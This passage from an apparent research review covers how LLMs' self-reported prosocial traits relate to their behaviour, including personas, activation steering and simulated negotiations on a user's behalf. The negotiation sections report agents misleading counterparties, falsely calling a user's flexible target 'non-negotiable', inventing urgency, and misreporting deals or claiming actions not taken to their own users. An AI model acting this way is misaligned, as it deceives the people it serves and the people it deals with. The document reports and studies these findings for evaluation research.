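If scores vary half as much, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.16, and detecting it would take about 320 models. Andric's chosen-altruism scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, or about one and a half scenarios out of 17. A correlation could therefore be weaker among models than among people just because the models differ less from one another.

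### Questions better suited to models

The questionnaires may fail because they ask about human traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with 300 items about things models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of those responses on the same five factors.

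Self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were informative, since they correlated at 0.51 with ratings from AI judges. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, yet their ratings of it correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. By the study's estimate, confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

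So human vocabulary is at most part of the problem. However, the upper limit of 0.18 applies to an average over five qualities, none of which is concern for others.

On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same answers. A developer who checked only against AI judges would have thought the self-reports fairly accurate.

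Trait questions may also be too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to behave in the task they were about to do, such as how carefully they would turn over the cards. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20. The table gives the average correlations within each model, across about 54 settings.

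| Behaviour | Questions in the same conversation | Questions in a separate conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three behaviours, the figures for the best Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07, even in the same conversation. The negative figures for stereotyping mean that a model gave more stereotyped answers when it had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

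The collapse for sycophancy came from a change in behaviour. Models described themselves similarly whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, with a correlation of 0.59, but their sycophancy in one arrangement was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. The questions had evidently influenced the behaviour they were meant to predict. If Maria asks her agent whether it will mention faults to buyers and it starts selling in the same conversation, it may mention the brake because she asked. If it answers her on Monday and opens a new conversation with Tom on Friday, it won't have her question to remind it.

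### Tasks first tested on people

The behavioural task may also cause a mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only tasks on which people's behaviour at least partly matched their questionnaire answers. In each of the 11 tasks, the respondent chose a number from 0 to 99, such as a number of points to allocate, and explained the choice. GPT-5.4 scored the number and the explanation together. For each of 14 models, the researchers averaged the squared difference between the questionnaire and behaviour scores across the Big Five traits.

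| Respondent | Agreeableness claimed (1–5) | Agreeableness shown (1–5) | Overall gap, all traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59 | 3.50 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | 3.49 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.08 | 3.79 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.53 | 3.54 | 1.834 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4.58 | 2.51 | 2.170 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.189 |

The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had the smallest gap, but it stayed near the middle of both scales, and a model that gives neutral answers everywhere would show no gap. The published averages for all 14 models imply a correlation of −0.10 between claimed and shown agreeableness. With so few models, the interval is wide (−0.60 to 0.45) and includes the small positive correlation found in people.

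In people, the two tasks closest to concern for others had the weakest correlations between behaviour and the matching questionnaire answers, at 0.28 for compassion and 0.21 for trust. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers revised or replaced tasks over three rounds until the correlations were significant.

Yang and colleagues also assigned personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on each trait. In 12 of the 14 models, the questionnaire answers came closer to the targets than the behaviour did. The personas still moved every model's behaviour at least part of the way towards the targets, so they changed more than what the models said. A behaviour score that ignored the persona would miss the two targets by at least 1 point on average, since they lie 2 points apart, but the actual misses averaged between 0.32 and 0.92. Part of that movement may come from the scoring, because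 a model can bring its score closer to the target by explaining its choice in character.

Whether a persona changes a model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on the task and on what the persona describes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a related result from altering models' internal activity. Changes derived from descriptions of a disposition affected behaviour 0.06 times as much as they affected self-report. For changes derived from a model's own choices, the ratio was 13.5.

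### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to models by asking about a general principle in ten wordings and then posing concrete cases. On fairness, the probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 20 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 25 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. On reciprocity, it shifted by 62 and 29 points. Some of the shift reflects a difference between the questions rather than inconsistency. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the concrete case the model has to choose a partner as "Peter". A model can consistently answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer partner.

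How well a model's stated values predict its choices can depend as much on the answers it is allowed to give as on the model itself. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, through abstract comparisons, and inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because forcing it to choose when it had no clear preference had added noise. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly always, and the correlation was often near zero or negative.

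The arrangement that gave the highest correlation is also the most realistic one for a delegate. Maria's agent can say that honesty and loyalty matter equally in general, but when dealing with Tom it must either mention the brake or not. Reminding a model of its stated priorities is not a reliable fix. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into the system prompt, the match often got worse, including in all the Claude models.

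Consistent answers to one kind of question don't guarantee that a model will act in line with them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' rankings of outcomes and their behaviour, even though a single ranking for each model predicted, on average, 94% of its further choices between outcomes.

### Partial exceptions among the largest models

In the 12-model study, Han and colleagues found that links matched the human direction more often in some large models. The share was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's share was reliably above 50%, and with 12 models tested, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would show such a result by luck.

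The follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues weakens the evidence for the exception. Qwen 235B's specific intentions and behaviour had a correlation of 0.72 within one conversation but −0.14 across separate ones. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations, at about 0.65 each, and neither is the largest model in its family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to act against its stated intentions, with a correlation of −0.53 within a single conversation.

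Other evidence on the effect of model size is conflicting. Among 16 models in *Mind the Gap*, capability correlated with better-matched rankings (0.58) when models could abstain only in the abstract comparisons, but not under the other two arrangements. In *ActTraitBench*, the gap grew from 0.23 in Qwen3 8B to 0.85 in the 32B version and 1.54 in the 235B version, though these models may differ in training as well as size.

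### Which human regularities hold in models

Some of the human correlations are uncertain. *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via Social Self-Efficacy* cites studies in which agreeableness was unrelated or negatively related to giving in the dictator game. A model without a positive correlation between the two may therefore still resemble some groups of people.

Models have been tested more for consistency across games than for any other regularity, but the data are still limited. In Li and Shirado's results for eight models, dictator giving and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlate at 0.34, close to the 0.4 typical of people. However, the interval runs from −0.48 to 0.84, and the eight models are four related pairs. Abels and colleagues tested consistency within each model. They fitted preferences to the model's one-sided choices, then used those preferences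 to predict its choices in the final round of cooperation games, where no later move could matter. The predictions were consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, and their error about the partner's payoff varied with the game and the model.

A cleaner test of traits could use a game from *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016). Besides the dictator game, its 560 participants played a game in which their own payoff was fixed and they chose only their partner's. A model playing this game would not have to weigh an imaginary payoff of its own against its partner's.

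The table sets the main regularities against the evidence from models.

| Regularity | In people | In models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO goes with cooperation | Correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4 | Experiments that assign an SVO compare versions of one model, not different models | Untested between models |
| Agreeableness goes with giving | About 0.16 in dictator games, with some contrary studies | −0.10 between claimed and shown agreeableness in 14 models, on tasks other than the dictator game | Not found, but the samples are too small to rule it out |
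| Honesty-Humility goes with giving | About 0.26 in dictator games | None of the studies above pairs the two | Untested |
| Deliberation reduces cooperation | No reliable causal effect | Large drops in some 2025 models, little or none in others | No firm human pattern to match |
| Larger stakes reduce the share given | Usually | Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share of larger imaginary sums | Fails in that model; untested with real stakes |
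| Generosity is consistent across games | About 0.4 between two games | 0.34 in eight related models; fitted preferences transfer poorly from one-sided choices to games | Unsettled between models; often fails within one |

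## Experiments that alter a model's regard for others

Researchers who correlate traits with behaviour across models have few independent models to study. An experiment avoids this shortage because the researcher can change one model and compare it with the original. It also gives better evidence about causes. If models that describe themselves as kind also give away more money, the reason may be that some companies train for both. But if a researcher tries to change only the supposed disposition and the giving changes too, the cause must be the disposition or something that changed along with it.

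That last qualification matters a good deal. Telling a model to be generous changes its instructions as well as any disposition, and a model that then gives more may just be following them. A change that alters conduct across unlike tasks is harder to explain as a verbal habit. The most useful tasks are those where concern for the other person and a liking for equal shares lead to different actions:

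| Task | Greater concern for the other person (higher w) | Stronger liking for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Divide $100 with someone | Give more | Move towards half |
| Send part of $100, of which the recipient gets only a quarter | Keep everything unless w exceeds 4 | Send more |
| Set the lowest ultimatum offer to accept | Accept less | Demand more |
| Take 180 points while the other player gets 60, or leave both with nothing | Take the points | Leave both with nothing, if the liking is strong enough |

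### Personas in the prompt

The simplest intervention is to describe a person and ask the model to act like them. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fill in a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies the model's last move. Before each game, the researchers gave the model a personality profile with one trait set to 1 or 5 and the others set to the model's own average from the questionnaire.

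Agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models. When agreeableness was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated. When it was 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the programs that defected or chose at random, and earned less than under any other profile. GPT-5 was more selective and lost less.

No human trait has a comparable effect, and agreeableness only weakly predicts prosocial behaviour in people. The wording of the profiles probably explains the difference. The lowest setting described the model as "strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", and the highest as "highly cooperative and trusting". In a game with moves named "Cooperate" and "Defect", such descriptions come close to telling the model which move to play. The agreeable personas in *The Personality Illusion* had no such obvious link to the task, and they barely changed the models' sycophancy.

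Without a profile, GPT-5 often defected in the final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. With a profile of its own average scores, it cooperated nearly all the time with partners that reciprocated, so it must usually have cooperated in the final round too. This result is harder to dismiss, because cooperating then gives up 2 points so that the partner gains 3. A selfish strategist would not do that, and GPT-5 did it even though its instructions were to get as many points as possible. A persona that Maria chose to make her agent pleasant might therefore also make it push less hard for the price she asked for.

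### Human SVO scores in a sequential game

A profile can also consist of a person's earlier choices. Saponara and colleagues took 56 sets of answers to the SVO slider from people who had also played the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and keep 75% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If neither player stops within six turns, both get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

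Passing is a sacrifice for a player who expects the other to stop next. If the first player stops at once, the payoffs are 30 and 10. If the first player passes and the second stops, they are 20 and 60. The first player gives up 10 points so that the other gains 50, which is worthwhile when w exceeds 0.2. The same calculation gives thresholds of 0.43, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.69 for the next four turns. The turn on which a player stops therefore roughly indicates w, although a selfish player may also pass, hoping the other will pass too.

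The researchers gave each model a person's six slider choices, the resulting angle and its category, and told the model to act accordingly. Models with higher assigned scores passed more often at nearly every turn, which matches the human pattern. But on the last turn of the version that can end with nothing for anyone, higher scores made the models slightly more likely to stop, so the models were not simply treating "prosocial" as a cue to pass.

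Assigning the scores also made the models play more like people. The average gap between the models' and people's chances of stopping shrank by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the other. Even so, in the first version, a player who flipped a coin at every turn was closer to the human data than six of the eight models. In the second, GPT-5.4 Mini came closest, although it usually failed a test of whether it understood the rules. A model can evidently match human play well without working out who gains and who loses.

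These experiments show that models can imitate a described person, which differs from their default behavior. When Saponara and colleagues assigned no score, a model's own slider answers did not predict how it played. Default behavior also changed between versions of the same product. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn when the game could end in equal shares, while GPT-5.4 stopped from the third turn on. So an SVO score is useful for telling a model whom to imitate, but much less useful for predicting what the model will do without that instruction.

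### When the outcome is another statement

Some studies assign a trait and then measure only what the model says it would do. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the PROSIM framework to create 104 simulated people whose profiles included traits such as empathic concern and altruistic tendency. These agents and 104 real people rated their willingness to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, recycle and share on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's average rating was 4.13, compared with 4.23 for people, and its ratings varied across the six situations much as people's did. Altruistic tendency influenced the ratings most in both groups.

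The resemblance is less impressive because the prompt supplied the trait and the outcome was a stated intention. The model only had to recognise that an altruistic person would express willingness to help. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that unfair policies reduced stated willingness by 25–32% when only some agents received recognition for the same contribution, and by 19–23% when the same task was a heavier burden for some than for others.

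The earlier version also included a task in which an agent with $10 chose whether to pay part of it to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided $30 unfairly. DeepSeek V3 punished unfair divisions at almost any price, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished at all. Much of an agent's conduct therefore depends on the underlying model rather than its profile.

The way a model is told its values also affects the results. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested seven models with questionnaires about charity, helping, personality and everyday behaviour, after each model had read that it greatly valued something, such as power or benevolence. The links between the models' values and their other answers correlated with the links found in people at 0.59 on average. When the models saw a completed values questionnaire instead of the description, the correlation fell to 0.42.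 An evaluator who tried only one way of conveying the values would not know how much the result depended on it.

### Prosocial leaders of a group

Giving one agent a persona can also affect the other agents in its group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had eight agents harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. The resource could hold 100 units and regrew after each harvest unless the agents had nearly emptied it. In some groups, a leader with an SVO persona wrote the group's policy and opened its discussions, while the other seven agents had neutral personas. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty.

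| Leader | Group's total harvest | Cycles survived | Leader's harvest per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | – |

The leader's own restraint explains only part of this. By a rough calculation from these averages, the seven neutral agents each took about 5 units per cycle under a prosocial leader, compared with about 8 for agents in groups with no leader. The leader's persona could affect these agents only through what the leader wrote. However, groups with an individualistic leader also did better than groups with no leader, so some of the benefit probably came from having a common policy.

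In other groups, the agents elected a leader each cycle and mostly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates. Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more than groups without leaders.

Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation with the opposite result. Less altruistic leaders kept their group alive longer, perhaps because they were better at pressing others to contribute. A persona that reliably changes how a leader behaves may therefore leave the people affected better or worse off.

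### The same persona in two roles

The ultimatum game directly tests carry-over because the same persona can make offers or respond to them. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models personas at five levels of the Dark Factor, a measure of what dark personality traits have in common. As proposers, the models chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32. As responders, they accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

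| Persona | Offered an equal split | Accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Least selfish | 91% | 69% |
| Middle level | 42% | 92% |
| Most selfish | 17% | 75% |

In both roles, the models' explanations mentioned fairness much less often as the personas became more selfish. Acceptance did not follow the same steady pattern, so Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personas changed the models' language but not their motivation.

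The weighted sum suggests a milder conclusion. An offer of €8 out of €40 is the same share as $2 out of $10, so anyone with w above −0.25 should accept it. Lowering w from 1 to 0 should therefore make fair offers less common but not change acceptance. The least selfish persona rejected most often, as someone who punishes unfairness would. The most selfish persona's high acceptance rate is a problem only if that persona was meant to be spiteful. Its description partly suggests this, since it includes a willingness to inflict harm.

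The human comparison is inconclusive. In the data that Ferraz and colleagues used, people with higher Dark Factor scores accepted the offer less often, but parts of the paper state that they accepted it more often.

The wording of the personas affected the results more than it should in a test of disposition. When the researchers spelled out what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance in five models changed from −0.29 to 0.46, and acceptance moved further from human rates in all five. Evaluators therefore cannot expect a description of selfishness to have the same effect in another prompt.

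### Features, vectors and steering

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity without changing the prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a recurring pattern in those numbers that researchers can isolate and often associate with a meaning. For example, one feature might make words such as "split" and "half" more likely. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection.

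An activation vector is a direction in the same space of numbers. Suppose a layer's three numbers were (2, 5, 1) after a generous prompt and (2, 1, 3) after a selfish one. Subtracting the second list from the first gives the vector (0, 4, −2). Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's numbers while the model answers. If a neutral prompt gives (2, 3, 2), adding half the vector produces the generous pattern, and subtracting half produces the selfish one. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and steering rarely reproduces a pattern so exactly.

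Zhang and colleagues used both ideas to study what changes inside Llama 3.1 8B when a prompt calls it "selfish" instead of "generous", which cut its giving by more than half:

1. They recorded the model's activations under two prompts that differed only in that one word.
2. They looked for features that separated the two prompts and did so consistently in eight further pairs, which used other amounts or wordings such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the 2,048 strongest, or 0.024% of all the features.
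3. They replaced the values of selected features under one prompt with the values from the other, a technique called activation patching.
4. They combined 655 of the features into a vector and added it under a neutral prompt.

The third step shows that some of these features affect giving. The most influential group was 328 features that were relatively active on reasoning problems. Setting them to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen candidate features lowered it by only 0.6 points, so the effect was not just general disruption.

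The vector also changed the model's behavior in other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money to the other player. It sent 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game, but had almost no effect on the answers to three number puzzles. Because the neutral prompts contained no word like "generous", these results are better evidence of a shared internal cause than the effects of a persona would be.

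It is less clear that concern for others is the cause. Adding the vector made the model demand more as the responder in the ultimatum game, whereas a higher w should make it accept smaller offers. The vector also made the model give more when the recipient got only a quarter of what it sent. Both changes fit a stronger preference for equal shares, and many of the fairness-related features promoted words such as "split", "50" and "middle". The vector may instead simply push the model towards middling amounts, and the puzzles alone can't rule this out because each has one correct answer.

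Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector from moral dilemmas instead of games. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 50 dilemmas with instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, and averaged the differences in its activations between the two kinds of instruction. Adding three times this vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. A pull towards an even split could not explain an average above $50. The vector also increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so its effect carried over from written advice about moral dilemmas to choices in both games.

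Steering away from altruism was less reliable. Subtracting up to twice the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more than that increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. The model may not represent altruism and selfishness as opposite ends of one scale, which is how the formula with a single w treats them. Stronger steering also damaged the answers, which sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and this damage could explain some of the odd results.

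Steering the model with a second vector, for forgiveness, made it send less money in a trust game after a betrayal, even though another model rated its answers as more forgiving. The steered model tended to recommend a small transfer of around $30 as a careful way to rebuild confidence. An evaluator who read only the explanations would have wrongly concluded that the model treated the other player better.

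Isolating one trait is also difficult with internal steering. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used vectors for the Big Five traits to steer Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Sakai and colleagues report that steering towards either agreeableness or conscientiousness made the model more cooperative and easier to exploit. In people, conscientiousness has almost no correlation with prosocial behaviour, so its vector may have represented something broader, such as a general tendency towards socially approved behaviour.

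### Training a model's character

Training is the closest of these interventions to altering a disposition because it changes the model's default behavior, while a persona or a vector works only while someone applies it. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of some training carry over to situations quite different from those in the training data. After older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misconduct almost disappeared in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution also helped.

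But training on examples that resembled the test raised the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The two accounts could both be right if the training material affects whether the effects of training carry over to new situations. Both give evaluators a reason to test a model in situations that look unlike anything its developer trained it on.

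Avoiding misconduct is also a lower standard than giving weight to other people's interests. An agent could pass every audit for deception and still refuse to offer Tom delivery, even if Maria would have agreed.

### Altered models acting for a user

None of these game experiments had the altered model act for someone else who would bear the loss, so it is unclear what a vector for altruism would do in the bicycle sale. Sun and Zhang defined altruism as benefiting others, often to the speaker's disadvantage. For Maria's agent, those others include Maria. The vector might make the agent care less about any payoff of its own, or work harder for her, without changing how it weighs Tom's interests against hers.

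A researcher could find out what steering changes by running the same sale with and without the vector and recording several outcomes separately. If steering raises the weight the agent gives Tom's interests to about one half, the agent should mention the brake and ask Maria whether it may offer delivery, but it should still refuse to take $10 off the price. If steering makes the agent generally compliant, the price should fall and the agent may reveal Maria's limit. If steering only changes the agent's language, Tom should get warmer messages and the same deal.

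## Simulated negotiations on a user's behalf

Researchers already simulate sales much like Maria's, using ordinary models instead of altered ones. They give an agent a user with stated wishes and have it bargain with a second agent that wants the opposite. Most of these tests are designed to measure how well the agent serves its user, so using them to learn how the agent treats the other side takes some extra work.

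### Value won and care taken

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has two settings. In the calendar setting, another person's agent requests a meeting. The user's agent has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each time slot, and the other side's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free for both, but the first request always conflicts with the user's calendar. In the marketplace setting, the user's agent buys a product from a seller's agent. Each side has a private reservation price, the worst price it would accept, and the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's reservation price.

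Each negotiation gets two scores. Outcome Optimality is the share of the available value that the agent won for its user, from 0 if the counterparty got everything to 1 if the user did. Due Diligence is how often the agent did what a simple rule-based negotiator would have done at the same point, such as checking the calendar before replying, opening with the user's favourite option and conceding only when better options had run out.

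Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a counterparty running on Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly every negotiation ended in agreement. In the marketplace, all four models scored at or near zero for Outcome Optimality, so the sellers kept almost the whole surplus. The models did better in calendar negotiations but still averaged below the midpoint. Instructing the models to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in calendar negotiations and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

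The models failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both scores in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models followed a sensible process but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks.

### What a bad price can mean

Suppose an agent is buying for a user who would pay up to $100, and the seller would accept as little as $60. If they make a deal, their combined gain is $40, whatever the price.

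| Price | User's gain | Seller's gain | Outcome Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $35 | $5 | 0.875 |
| $80 | $20 | $20 | 0.5 |
| $95 | $5 | $35 | 0.125 |

If the agent gives the seller's payoff a weight of w relative to its user's, it values a deal at price p as

U = (100 − p) + w × (p − 60)

As in the haggling over Maria's bicycle, an agent with any w below 1 wants the best price it can get for its user. At w = 0.9 the three deals are worth 39.5, 38 and 36.5, which is the same order as at w = 0. The score therefore cannot detect moderate concern for the seller, and a deal at $95 has several possible explanations:

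- The agent was generous. It gave the seller more weight than its own user, or it gave money away to be agreeable.
- The agent bargained weakly. The seller opened at $120, and $95 looked like a success.
- The seller manipulated the agent, for example by inventing another buyer who had offered $94.

All three agents would score 0.125. The other prices are ambiguous too. An agent that prefers an equal split would aim for $80, but two equally stubborn agents might also settle on it. At $65, the agent may have bargained well or lied about a cheaper shop. Due Diligence can identify an agent that made no effort, but an agent can follow every step and still believe a false story. The calendar setting has the same problem, because the two sides' preferences are exact opposites.

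Other evidence favours weak bargaining as the main explanation. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models trade groceries with copies of themselves. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices while the other knew only a range. The uninformed side took most of the gain, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will. As sellers who knew the buyer's reservation price, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 29% of the gain and GPT-5.5 kept 41%.

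The informed agents gave up most of the money to their counterparties, but not out of kindness, since they were also misleading them. A judging model rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side drifted towards the uninformed side's extreme opening price. The same effect may have lowered Microsoft's marketplace scores, since the seller there always named the first price.

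Training an agent to win more value can make its conduct worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for its share of the gain, trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45% of the gap between the two limits, and their honesty rating fell by 0.35. Trained sellers lost up to 0.72 points of honesty. In one version, they sold at an average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. A developer who trained an agent to raise its Outcome Optimality and checked nothing else could get the same result.

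### Finding where an agent stops helping

A test can separate generosity from weak bargaining by fixing the price first, then giving the agent other ways to help the counterparty. Suppose Maria's agent and Tom have agreed on $250, and the agent's notes include several things it could still do for Tom.

| What the agent could do | Cost to Maria | Gain to Tom | Worthwhile if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
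| Hand the bicycle over on Friday, when Maria is at home anyway | $0 | $15 | 0 |
| Copy the service records for Tom | $2 | $20 | 0.1 |
| Deliver the bicycle | $10 | $30 | 0.33 |
| Add a spare wheel that Maria could sell | $40 | $50 | 0.8 |
| Take $40 off the price | $40 | $40 | 1 |
| Courier Tom a receipt he already has | $10 | $0 | never |

An agent that delivers the bicycle but keeps the wheel has a w between 0.33 and 0.8. The evaluator should also vary the sums while keeping their ratio fixed. If the agent will spend $10 of Maria's money to save Tom $30 but not $100 to save him $300, its choice depends on the size of the cost as well as on how the two interests compare. The agent might also treat $100 as more than it may spend without asking Maria, so the evaluator should record asking her as a separate outcome.

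The last row is a control. Couriering the receipt helps nobody, so an agent that agrees to do it is giving way to a request. Varying what Tom says separates the explanations further. These invented results, out of 20 trials each, show the patterns to look for:

| Situation | Generous agent | Weak bargainer | Easily deceived agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers, though Tom has not asked | 18 | 1 | 1 |
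| Couriers the receipt when Tom asks | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Takes $40 off when Tom simply asks | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Takes $40 off when Tom invents a cheaper rival | 2 | 18 | 16 |

Maria's instructions should also state how much she would spend to help a buyer. If they are silent, the test measures the agent's default.

### What changes when the user takes part

Microsoft's agents received their user's preferences at the start and then worked alone. Maria would more likely answer questions during the sale and approve the final price. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a framework called PRESENT to test what difference the user's involvement makes. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, they report on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model played seven negotiation games, and each game was run 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200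 runs.

In the version without a user, each agent's prompt contained the preferences of the person it represented. In the other version, one side's agent had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, while the other side's agent still worked alone. The user gave the agent its opening guidance, answered its questions in a private channel and had to consent to the deal, but could not see the agents' conversation with each other.

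Agents with a user won payouts 13.7% higher on average. They conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand more often (17.4% of runs versus 2.9%). In one run, the user said a figure was a target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

The payout gain was statistically significant in the five games where the two sides divide a fixed sum once they agree, so a better price for the user is a worse one for the counterparty. A user's presence made no clear difference in the other two games, where the sides value several items differently and can both gain by trading. These two games would also suit a graded-cost test. An agent that gives up firewood worth 3 points to its user so that the other camper gains 5 is acting as if w were above 0.6.

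Pan and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to check for misconduct. Misconduct towards the counterparty meant false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency, and terms outside what the parties could negotiate. Misconduct towards the user meant misreporting the negotiation, claiming actions the agent had not taken, and inventing urgency. The table gives the share of runs with at least one instance.

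| Condition | Change in payout | Misconduct towards counterparty | Misconduct towards user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | 2.6% | – |
| User who replies only with a fixed, neutral message | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| User who gives real guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| User who takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The agents' misconduct towards counterparties roughly doubled when a user was fully involved. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase. The agents also misbehaved more with a user who contributed nothing than with no user, so better instructions from the user would probably not prevent the misconduct.

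The agents misled their users in an average of 14.3% of runs. This figure has no baseline, since an agent without a user has nobody to mislead. It also depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which misled its user in 50% of runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Without Haiku, the average falls to about 9%. Much of the misleading seems to happen when the agent asks its user to approve a deal. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, removing the approval step cut the rate from 13.4% to 4.3%. Letting the user read the agents' conversation did not reduce it.

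Agents that misbehaved did not earn more. Across the six kinds of misconduct, the largest positive correlation with payout was 0.03. In the games with a fixed sum to divide, this suggests that misconduct rarely cost the counterparty much money. Carelessness may explain much of the misconduct, because the most common fault towards counterparties was a misstatement about the negotiation, such as claiming that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. The counterparty has reason to object to a false statement whatever its cause, but a careless agent is different from one that gives the counterparty's interests no weight.

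### Simulated users and automated judges

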